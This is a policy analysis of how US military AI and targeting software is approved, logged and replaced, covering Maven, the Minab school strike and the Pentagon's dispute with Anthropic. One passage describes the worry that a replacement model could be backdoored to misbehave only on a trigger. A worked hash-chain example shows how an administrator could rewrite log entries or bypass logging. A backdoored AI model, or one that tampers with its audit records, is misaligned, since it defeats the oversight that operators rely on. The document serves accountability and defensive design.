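### Who decides that a change is safety-critical

Much depends on whether software is labelled "safety-critical", but Instruction 8430.01 neither defines the label nor assigns anyone to apply it. Components must set up a "risk-based review". This requirement and the rule on delegation together probably let a programme office or the development team itself decide whether software is safety-critical.

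A team could easily get it wrong in good faith. The merging function moves targets, so most people would call it safety-critical after seeing the barn, but before that it looked like a way to tidy a cluttered screen. The prompt telling a language model to write one-sentence summaries looks like an editorial preference. It is also unclear whether that prompt, or a number in a settings file, counts as software under the instruction, whose definition covers computer programs and recorded material such as source code and algorithms.

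One remedy is to list in advance every function that affects where a target appears, how the software identifies it, whether it is shown as near a protected site and which weapon the software proposes. Any change that touches a listed function, by whatever route, would then need human approval. Someone outside the delivery team would have to control the list, because the team saves time whenever a function is left off it.

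### Rules that exist in the wrong documents

The missing definition is one case of a wider problem. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the rules for the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's preferred process for buying software. Real programmes take years and outsiders can rarely see their documents, so they used policy scenario analysis, in which analysts apply the actual rules to an invented programme and record where they give no guidance.

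The researchers' main scenario was a targeting system that operates where communications are poor, combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence, and recommends targets to a human operator. They compared it with a conventional flight-planning program that followed the same steps, which let them separate gaps specific to AI from vagueness that affects all software. Each scenario had five episodes: obtaining and labelling data, designing tests, securing the release, managing the system over its life, and arranging human oversight. The researchers rated the guidance for each episode as explicit, partial or absent.

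In their worked example, they rated the guidance on the targeting system's data as partial. The rules covered how to protect training data and negotiate the rights to it, but did not specify how to record the data's origin or how good the labels had to be. A programme could comply with all of them and still train a model on images with hardly any crane trucks, as in the earlier example of a model that mistook cranes for rocket launchers.

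Lugo and Davis found consistent support for modular delivery and general cybersecurity. Guidance was weaker or absent on training data, tracing which model produced which result, deciding when to retrain a model and dealing with a decline in its performance. Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, but most of the AI-specific controls are not built into the acquisition, test and cybersecurity strategies that a programme manager has to produce. Each office therefore has to work out for itself what applies. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a branch for AI to the pathway, with more specific requirements for the documents.

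These ratings are the researchers' own judgments of planning rules, not of what happened in any real programme. An experienced office might fill the gaps without being told. The study used the rules as of November 2025. Instruction 8430.01 has since added a requirement to set performance benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. That covers part of the gap, but the instruction does not specify how far performance must fall before someone has to retrain the model or switch it off.

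### Prototypes, exceptions and waivers

Instruction 8430.01 excludes software developed with money from Budget Activities 1 to 4. These are the Pentagon's funding categories for basic research, applied research, advanced technology development, and advanced components and prototypes. The exclusion ends if the software "transitions into acquisition or operational use".

Excluding prototypes is reasonable because researchers need to build rough versions quickly and throw most of them away. Preparing a full evidence package for each one would waste time. The exclusion lifts only this instruction's rules, so a prototype still needs permission to run on a military network.

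The instruction does not define operational use, so it is difficult to tell when it begins. A prototype in a laboratory is clearly outside the term and a system that picks targets in a war is clearly inside it. The beta software that helped to fire a howitzer in the Army's 2025 exercise is harder to place, because it helped to fire a real shell but not at a real enemy. War can also shorten the time between building a prototype and giving it to users with real tasks. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reported on technical experts who worked beside staff of US Transportation Command during the Iran war. Those apps are not evidence that anyone has exploited the exclusion, because they were for a transport command and the funding category behind them is not public.

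The instruction applies to excluded software once it enters operational use. But its human-approval rule covers changes, and an AI agent may have made thousands of them by then. The instruction does not specify whether people must review those earlier changes. If they need not, a finished prototype could enter operational use with bad changes that no person has reviewed, although later changes would need human approval.

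The provision on exceptions is much shorter. A component that wants to depart from the instruction requests an "alternate approach" through an online portal, where it can also find the procedure. The instruction gives no criteria, names no approver and sets no time limit. Exceptions are normal in large organisations, and the process for this one may be demanding, but readers can't tell from the public text whether a senior official would have to approve an exception for a targeting system.

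A third route is the Barrier Removal Board, which the Pentagon created in January 2026 under its AI strategy. The board can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* credits this effort with removing rules that should have gone long ago. But the paper criticizes the Pentagon for not building up the staff and infrastructure to evaluate what it then deployed, and concludes that the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". Instruction 8430.01 is department policy, so the board may be able to waive some of its requirements too. There is no public sign that the board has waived the human-approval rule, but the rule is less protected than it would be as law.

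### Automated approval

The Pentagon is also trying to speed up its approval gates without removing them. Stanley described a pilot in which AI agents do compliance tasks and write the documents for an authorization to operate. Army Cyber Command has built a set of automated checks that produce a report for security officials. In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) describes it as a service that uses AI to scan companies' code in an isolated environment.

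| Process | Earlier approval time | New approval time | Basis for the new time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents for authorization documents | Up to 2 years | Not given | Pilot |
| Army Cyber Command's automated checks | 7 months | 2 hours on average | Army Cyber Command's own account |
| Project Gatekeeper | Months | Minutes | Officials' goal before launch |

After the launch, an Army general repeated that secure code "can pass in minutes", according to MeriTalk's *Navy, Army Leaders Push Business System Modernization to Boost Readiness* (2026). Companies whose code fails learn why and can resubmit. None of these accounts gives the number of faults the old and new processes caught or missed, so they are evidence only of speed.

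The effect of automating approval paperwork depends on what people learn from it. In *Talking to Ourselves*, an online essay, a soldier dismisses authorization as checklist compliance more than real cybersecurity. If he is right, an AI agent that fills in the checklist does little harm and frees people to look for weaknesses. But if officials do learn from the documents, they may learn less from fluent text that no engineer had to think through. Writing a safety justification by hand is tedious, but an engineer doing it may discover that the software has no valid justification.

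Scans are different because they examine the code itself. The lead for research and development at the Army Cyber Command centre told Wills that the automated assessment takes about five minutes, and that software with all green lights counts as secure enough for most Army systems at any classification level. That may be a reasonable standard for security, but it doesn't establish whether the software suits its task. This distinction is especially important for Gatekeeper because companies can submit code before they have a contract, when the Army may not yet know where it will use the product. For example, a tool that merges map markers and passes the scan would be harmless in a supply office but could misplace targets in a strike cell.

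Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, gave Lawrence the best argument for the project. He said the Army had done "weird janky things" to bring in new software, and that without a workable way to bring it in, he could not be sure how code was getting in. A fast, monitored approval gate may therefore control more software than a strict one that people avoid.

### The case for speed

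*The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade* (Ziller, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how slow approval affects a unit. Ziller writes as a soldier in the 82nd Airborne's 1st Brigade who deployed in support of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The brigade spent 3,500 hours on integration and waited weeks for minor changes to data routes. It had access to Maven Smart System but connected only some of its sensors and digital systems to it. Operators sent targeting data to the fire direction systems by hand, and the whole process remained too slow for combat.

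Each week without a data route, people had to copy and correct coordinates by hand, and people who do this under pressure make mistakes. The delay therefore had its own risks, which no one reviewed at any approval gate, so it would be misleading to treat it as the safe alternative to a fast change.

Approval gates did not cause all of the trouble. Much of the work went into dealing with incompatible systems that different organisations had built at different times. Ziller does not separate engineering time from time spent waiting for approval. The 25th Infantry Division, with generous funding and engineers on hand, demonstrated a fully digital chain from sensor to gun, mostly in training conditions. This suggests that technical support accounted for much of the difference, although Ziller argues that engineers alone would not have resolved the approval delays.

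His proposals in War on the Rocks would give lower-level commanders more money and authority. Brigade commanders could approve individual purchases of commercial equipment and software up to $50,000 and technical service contracts up to $100,000. Division commanders could approve connections between systems. Brigades would get dedicated technical support and direct access to AI developers. He would keep the existing rules on spending, competition, cybersecurity, safety and fielding, and would not change targeting authority or human judgment over the use of force. Larger software projects would still need separate approval.

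The proposal to let a division commander approve changes is more attractive than simply removing a gate, because the commander has a strong reason to approve a useful change quickly and also answers for a bad strike. But the commander would need someone able to examine the change. A headquarters that checked only whether the no-strike list arrived would have approved the route that refreshed it just once a day.

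An older case shows how much harm a late software correction can do. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense*, a 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, traced the failure to a small rounding error in how the software calculated time. The error grew the longer the system ran, and after more than 100 hours the battery was searching for the missile hundreds of metres from the right place. Israeli users had reported the drift on 11 February. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on the 26th, a day after the strike.

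The correction was ready five days after the warning but took ten more to arrive. The Army attributed that delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime, so a faster approval gate would not have closed most of the gap. Restarting the system would also have cleared the error, but the Army had warned its units about very long running times without telling them how long was too long. Faster delivery or a more precise warning might have saved those soldiers.

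### Power, information, time and no way round

An approval gate has an effect only if someone can stop the change. A recent Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems makes approval easier than refusal. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any denial. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the office of the Secretary of War. This is a fair response to officials who leave requests unanswered. But the announcement mentions no duty to explain an approval, so an official with a vague but sound concern may find it safer to approve. Requiring a short written reason for either decision would remove that bias. Under continuous authorization, someone must also be able to stop releases already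 in use, so units need a tested way to return to the earlier version. Instruction 8430.01 lists rollback among its resilience requirements.

The approving official also needs to know how the change affects targets. For the corrected merging function, a programme could run the old and new versions on the same recorded drone video and list every target that moved, appeared or vanished. The official would see that the barn had vanished and that the moving truck now appeared twice. A one-page comparison like this would be more useful than a long list of clean security scans, and an automated pipeline could produce one for every release.

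Officials need time to read the page, and the faster processes do not automatically provide it. An official who oversaw 20 systems with weekly releases would have two hours for each in a 40-hour week, even with no other work. Staffing is also thin at lower levels. *Talking to Ourselves*, written by a soldier, says that one person handles software updates and new devices for more than 50 companies like his. Automation helps if it removes the routine cases and leaves people enough time for the rest. If a programme uses the time saved to send through more releases, the official will soon have to skim the page again.

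Finally, every change must pass through the gate. Prototypes, exceptions and settings that administrators edit directly can bypass it, and so can the software that users can now build inside platforms that already have permission to run. DefenseScoop reported that an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne has made its own AI tools in Maven Smart System to gather information on personnel and equipment. The battalion may well have had these tools checked. But if soldiers can build a staffing tool inside Maven, they may also be able to build one that sorts targets, and it would not be checked at a gate that covers only Maven's own releases. To find changes that bypassed the gate, a programme could regularly compare the code, settings and user-built tools running in a command post with the approved versions.

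## Audit logs and software provenance

A programme needs trustworthy records of both the approved software and the software running in a command post to check that they match. Those records are most needed after a bad strike. If the howitzer in the invented mission fires at the midpoint between two trucks and hits the barn, an investigator has to find out which release, model, configuration and data produced the recommendation, who saw it, and what they did.

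An audit log records who or what did what, when, and on which software version, so investigators can use it to trace a strike back to a software release. They can then use provenance, a verifiable record of where software came from and how it was built, to trace that release back to the code and the people who changed it.

### Joining the records

The answer is usually spread over several systems, so the records need identifiers in common.

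| Record | What it holds | Identifiers that lead to other records |
|---|---|---|
| Fire order | Aim point, gun, time of firing | Target number |
| Decision entry | Who opened the card, what they did and when | Target number, user, card number |
| Saved card | Image, label, map and summary as the commander saw them | Card number |
| Recommendation entry | Detections, scores, proposed position | Target number, release, model, configuration and data versions |
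| Configuration record | Settings and model instructions, and who changed them | Configuration version |
| Data record | Contents of each feed and when it last updated | Data version |
| Release record | Code changes, reviewers, test results | Release number |

The investigator starts with the fire order for target 17. The recommendation entry for that target lists two detections 80 metres apart, a single proposed position between them, and the software release, 42. The record for release 42 includes the new merging function and the name of the reviewer who accepted it. If the programme kept the original drone data, the investigator can run it through releases 41 and 42. Release 41 produces two targets and release 42 produces one, which is strong evidence that the new function caused the error.

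Without the release number, the investigator would have to guess the version from the time of the strike. That guess could easily be wrong if two command posts installed the update on different days.

Replaying the data works less well for a language model, which may summarise the same input differently each time. The Department of Defense's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* warns about this and about vendors who update a model without notice. It advises software teams to log prompts, outputs, model versions and the trail of decisions. The guide covers software development tools, but its advice also suits the commander's card. A programme should save the summary itself, because it may not be able to generate the same one again.

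### Bills of materials and signed builds

A software bill of materials lists the components in a release and their versions, including components that other components depend on. If a mapping library turns out to round coordinates badly, a programme can search its bills of materials for every release that contains the library. The Department of Defense guide describes equivalents for AI. A model bill of materials covers a model's architecture, weights and version, and a data card documents its training data. The investigator might have learned from a good data card that the recognition model's training data included few crane trucks.

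Signed build provenance links a finished release to its source code. It relies on a hash, a short string calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. The build system writes a statement containing the release's hash, the source code version and the build steps, then signs it with a secret key. A unit that receives the release checks the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the statement to check that nobody altered the file on the way.

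The faulty merging function would pass both checks, because the build system built exactly what the developer wrote. The checks would also miss a threshold that an administrator edited after installation, because the release file would be unchanged, so configurations need their own hashes and records.

### A hash chain with three entries

Investigators also need to know whether someone has altered the log. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Real hash functions are impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It multiplies the previous hash by three, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 00 as the previous hash.

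| Entry | Event | Number | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Display threshold set to 0.70 | 70 | 00 | 70 |
| 2 | Display threshold set to 0.80 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| 3 | Commander approves target 17 | 17 | 90 | 87 |

The hash of entry 2 comes from 3 × 70 + 80 = 290, and the hash of entry 3 comes from 3 × 90 + 17 = 287.

Suppose the higher threshold caused the software to miss a real rocket launcher, and an administrator later rewrites entry 2 to show 0.70. The entry's hash becomes 80, from 3 × 70 + 70 = 280. Entry 3 still contains 90 as the previous hash, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

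A careful administrator would also recalculate entry 3, changing the final hash from 87 to 57. The chain would then be consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original final hash could detect the change. A programme should therefore regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the administrator's control.

Now suppose the administrator changed the threshold by a route that isn't logged. The commander's approval becomes the second entry, with a hash of 27, from 3 × 70 + 17 = 227. Every hash in this chain is correct, because nobody altered an entry. Only a comparison with something outside the log, such as a daily copy of the settings, can reveal the missing change. Likewise, a gun's own count of rounds fired could reveal an approval that nobody logged.

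### The record-keeping rules in Instruction 8430.01

The Department of War's Instruction 8430.01 requires bills of materials and build provenance for the software it covers. Paragraph 3.6.f also requires teams to keep a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and to include it in the evidence package for the release.

In the barn case, this record would identify the model behind the coding agent. It need not include the prompt, so the investigator might never learn whether the developer asked for 100 metres or the agent chose that distance. The paragraph, read literally, also excludes the recognition model that labels trucks in the field, because that model neither writes nor tests software. The release's bill of materials may list the recognition model, but the instruction does not explicitly require this.

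Paragraph 3.6.d permits only AI development tools that designated authorities can audit and monitor, but it does not require anyone to audit them. The security data that US Cyber Command specifies under paragraph 2.11.b includes event logs, which are meant for cyber defence but could help to show who changed a pipeline.

None of the three paragraphs requires a record of who saw a recommendation, what they were shown or what they decided. The closest is paragraph 2.8.p, which requires components to manage the records that software creates or receives, and to keep them according to approved schedules even after the software leaves service. This rule covers the commander's card if a targeting system saves it, but does not require the programme to save it. Other orders, some of them classified, may well require records of targeting decisions.

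The instruction also directs components to minimise personal information in provenance records and related telemetry, but investigators need to know who approved a change. A programme could meet both needs by logging a code for each reviewer and having a small office keep the list matching codes to names.

### How logs fail in the field

The first NGC2 prototype lacked activity logging, but units can also lose logs that their software does create. When jamming cuts a brigade off, its staff may keep working on local copies while the log builds up on a computer in a vehicle. If the vehicle burns, the unit loses the log, which may cover the hours of heaviest fighting.

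Mismatched clocks can make an innocent person look careless. Suppose a server adds the barn to the no-strike list at 14:02, and the log shows that the commander approved the strike at 14:04. If the command post's clock runs five minutes fast, the commander actually approved the strike at 13:59, before the barn was on the list. The programme can avoid this confusion by recording in each decision entry which version of the list the card used.

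Shared accounts make it hard to tell who took an action. A strike cell may stay logged in under one name through several shifts because logging out in the middle of a mission takes time. An investigator then knows which account approved the target but has to rely on duty rosters and people's memories to work out who was using it. A badge that switches users in a second would probably help more than a stricter password rule.

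A contractor may also hold part of the record, such as the log of a model that runs on its servers. Instruction 8430.01 requires contracts to give the government access to data on software teams' performance. Under the same instruction, software subscription contracts "should" include data rights and incident reporting where policy allows. Neither provision clearly guarantees access to everything a model returned to a particular user on a particular day, so a programme should write that access into the contract in advance.

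Storage costs lead programmes to delete data early, especially video. If a system overwrites its drone footage after 30 days and an inquiry opens 40 days after an incident, nobody can replay the detections. Keeping everything makes the log too large to read manually. If 200 users each generate an entry every five seconds, the log grows by about 3.5 million entries a day, which would take one person 40 days of nonstop reading at one entry per second. Automated searches can find the few entries that matter, provided the identifiers match. A programme can test this before a disaster by reconstructing an ordinary decision.

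### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, on land that had been part of the same compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

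Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that on 13 March the Pentagon announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside US Central Command, which was running the war. The general submitted findings in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing sources, that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest but had not set a date. The public therefore knows about the findings only through unnamed officials.

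Much of what those officials describe is a failure to keep records current. Some of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of CNN's reporting, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unchecked. The targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records, but CNN's sources said senior commanders set the warnings aside to move quickly.

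One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database. Targeting staff used the database record, which still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon has published no finding that attributes the strike to AI. According to the officials, the wrong classification was in the database before Maven processed it. They do not describe a faulty release, model or setting, so there is no public basis for attributing the strike to a bad software change.

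Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. That review was not mandatory and might not have caught the error. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported. The mission faulted the United States for failing to do everything feasible to verify the target.

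Within two weeks of the strike, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and more than a hundred House colleagues asked in a letter whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the target. The same week, 46 Democratic senators signed a similar letter demanding a swift investigation, according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026). The House members' were reasonable first questions, but the Pentagon could answer yes to both without revealing what the human had checked.

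In July, Senator Kaine (2026) asked how analysts report concerns about a target, how the department then reviews the target, and why the school stayed on the list for years. According to his letter, the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. If so, each revalidation should have left an entry with the reviewer's name, the date and the images the reviewer consulted.

NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that leaders of the House Armed Services Committee did not have a clear picture of how the military was using AI in the war. The committee's chair said he was busy and was not looking for that kind of detail.

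The public record identifies the bad data and indicates that senior commanders approved the strike. It does not show which Maven release, models or settings were in use, who revalidated the site, or what the commanders saw. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the warnings, while Bloomberg's said staff expected Maven to flag old information. The warnings may never have reached the Maven screen, which would call for a better data route, or they may have appeared there and been dismissed, which would be for commanders to correct. A saved copy of the screen and a log of each user's actions would show which happened, and the Pentagon may have both.

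Even good records are of little use to people who cannot read them. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, although they could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the imagery and other intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay since April came from failures going back years. That is plausible, since tracing years of revalidations takes time, but it does not explain why so few officers could see the interviews.

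Palantir added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. No public account includes the release number, the test results or the number of false alarms.

The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on the strike within 30 days of completing it. For several months, officials have described the investigation as nearly complete, but the Pentagon still calls it ongoing, and the 30 days would not begin until it is finished.

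## Replacing the AI model inside a fielded system

A log can record that a programme replaced an AI model, but the programme needs to know beforehand what the new model will do differently. Code review is a poor way to find out. In the invented command post, a language model writes the summary on the commander's card, and a developer might replace it by changing the model's name in a settings file. A reviewer can confirm that the new name is right and that the software still runs. But the model is a file of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them how its summaries will describe a truck.

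The same surrounding code can then produce a different card. Suppose the card fits 200 characters. The old model put any doubt about a target at the start of its summary, but the new one puts it at the end, where the screen cuts it off. Every automated test still passes because text arrives in the right place. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a conceptual paper on dependence on AI suppliers, Wei and Shu (2026) warn that even a beneficial update may change which errors a model makes and which requests it will process.

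The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes a problem at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts because the agency was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Two models from one company, with nearly the same name, can therefore differ in what they refuse, and a unit that swapped one for the other might discover this only when the new model refused a prompt.

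### Two models that each score 95%

Suppose a programme tests two language models on the same 200 questions about intelligence reports. Each model gets ten wrong, so both score 95%.

| Type of question | Questions | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of reports | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Reports translated into English | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Everything else | 130 | 0 | 0 |

After months with the old model, operators know that it gets a quarter of dates wrong, so they check every date against the original report and accept the other answers. This catches all ten errors. When the programme installs the new model, they keep checking dates, which are now all correct, and accept ten wrong answers about translated reports. The score has not changed, but ten errors now get past the operators instead of none.

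They may be slow to learn the new pattern, because a mistranslated report can look normal. The programme could have warned them if it had compared the models question by question, because on 20 of the questions one model was right and the other was wrong. The total score doesn't show these differences, so both models would pass if the programme set its benchmark under Instruction 8430.01 at 95%.

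Real errors overlap more than these do, and real operators are less consistent. Still, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, in War on the Rocks, argues that reliability depends heavily on the task. It cites a benchmark on which the most capable general-purpose models made up answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions.

### The 30-day rule

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors so that programmes can field each new model within 30 days of its public release. The department is to treat a vendor's ability to meet that schedule as a primary criterion when it buys models.

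War on the Rocks describes the rule as a requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days. The rule itself is a little looser. It requires a schedule that makes fast deployment possible, and the office could in principle hold a model back. But the same paragraph of the strategy says the department cannot work with models that are months or years old, so an official who delayed a new model would be going against the strategy's plain intent.

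The strategy does not require anyone to evaluate a replacement model within the 30 days, and it names no test, pass mark or approving official. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", some of which the Barrier Removal Board can waive. The only benchmark it orders for models concerns "objectivity", and is meant to keep out models whose ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers. It also orders measures of usage and mission impact, but these require a model that is already in use. Other rules still apply, including those in Instruction 8430.01, and the strategy does not forbid a programme from testing a model during the 30 days.

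Long delays also do harm. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret government cloud. In the code-review tests by Yang and colleagues, the best AI reviewer did far better than one using a model about five months older. A unit that waits 18 months may keep making errors that a newer model would avoid. The DoD strategy openly accepts the danger of moving too fast, on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may well be right for a model that drafts emails and wrong for one that summarises targets, but the strategy doesn't distinguish between them.

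The rule also creates a lot of work for testers. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 models a year, or one every 11 days, and would usually have two or three in hand at once. According to War on the Rocks, the department did not expand its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match and relies on benchmarks that vendors provide. The Responsible AI Office, which does most of this work in practice, lost staff this year.

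The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), goes further on testing than the strategy does. It requires agencies to test and evaluate AI systems and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods. War on the Rocks attributes a one-month deployment deadline to this memorandum as well, but the published text contains no such deadline.

### Claude in Maven Smart System

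The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led to the best-documented attempt to remove a model from US military systems. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit all lawful uses of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. The war with Iran began the next day, and US Central Command used Claude through Maven Smart System to help generate and rank targets. In early March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

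The Pentagon's main argument is that Anthropic should not control military operations. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that officials call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. He also warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that the military needs full access to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems and that operational control does not belong to a tech company, MeriTalk reported.

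Anthropic's main argument is about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that it might collect more information about Americans than officials intended if they used it for mass surveillance. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also told the court that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude or alter a model after deployment, so it has no technical way to enforce its limits.

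The courts split over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

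By the time of the rulings, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. It argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" replacement. This worry is reasonable, because a model could behave well in every test and misbehave only when it met a particular trigger. But Lin noted that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

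In May, about two months after the designation, sources told CBS News that Maven's interface at African Lion relied on Claude. This was still within the transition period, as Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. The Pentagon may have needed the time to find and install a substitute, or a court's suspension of one of the designations may have made the replacement less urgent.

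In the latest official statement, on 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for war or supply-chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a wider list than the two limits in the court record. His answer implies that Claude no longer helps with targeting in Maven, but in the quoted exchange he did not mention Maven or name a substitute.

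Government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a defence system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under that reading, a programme could remove Claude from a targeting interface while its contractor kept using Claude to write the code.

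If the Pentagon has replaced Claude in Maven, it has published no test of the replacement. Before approving each new Claude model for operations, cloud providers and the department give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses, according to the District Court's order. The government did not dispute this account, but the order contains no test results. The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when it identified objects with 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. Those figures measure object identification, so they don't help in judging a new language model. Classified test results may exist. The most useful result for operators would be a list of the kinds of questions that the new model gets wrong and the old one got right.

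### Who can change the model

A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time, sometimes without telling customers. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic delivers a finished model and cannot access it afterwards, according to the District Court's order. Anthropic cannot patch Claude there like ordinary software, so each new model replaces the entire old one. But Anthropic still decides what the next version is like and when to offer it.

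An integrator builds the platform around the model, as Palantir does with Maven. Depending on its contract, the integrator may choose which model answers a request, write the model's instructions and decide how much of the answer appears on the screen. It could send easy questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to a better model, and operators would see a single assistant whose reliability varied for no visible reason.

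The government can approve, refuse or order a replacement, and its reasons may have little to do with the quality of the model's answers. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before he ordered its removal. Testers then have to assess a substitute by a deadline set for other reasons.

The White House's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This covers integrators as well as vendors. But the memorandum doesn't define "materially", so a programme office and its contractor could disagree about whether an edited instruction or a new routing rule needs approval.

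### Pinned versions, side-by-side trials and retained models

A programme pins a model when it specifies one exact version and keeps it until someone approves a change. This protects operators' habits, because the model's typical errors stay much the same. Michael warned in his memorandum that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, but a pinned model on the government's own systems does not change. Its answers can still get worse if the enemy adopts new vehicles or radio slang. The instructions and data feeds can also change, so a programme has to pin or log those separately. If the vendor hosts the model, the programme can't check the file's hash and has to trust the vendor's version label. A programme that keeps one version for a year will conflict with the 30-day rule.

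In a side-by-side trial, both models receive the same inputs, but operators see only the old model's answers. In the example with 200 questions, if the models shared no errors, they would disagree on 20 questions, and staff would find every error by examining those. If the models gave the same wrong answer to six questions, they would disagree on only eight, and staff would miss the six shared errors. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, staff should also run the old model twice to see how much disagreement is normal.

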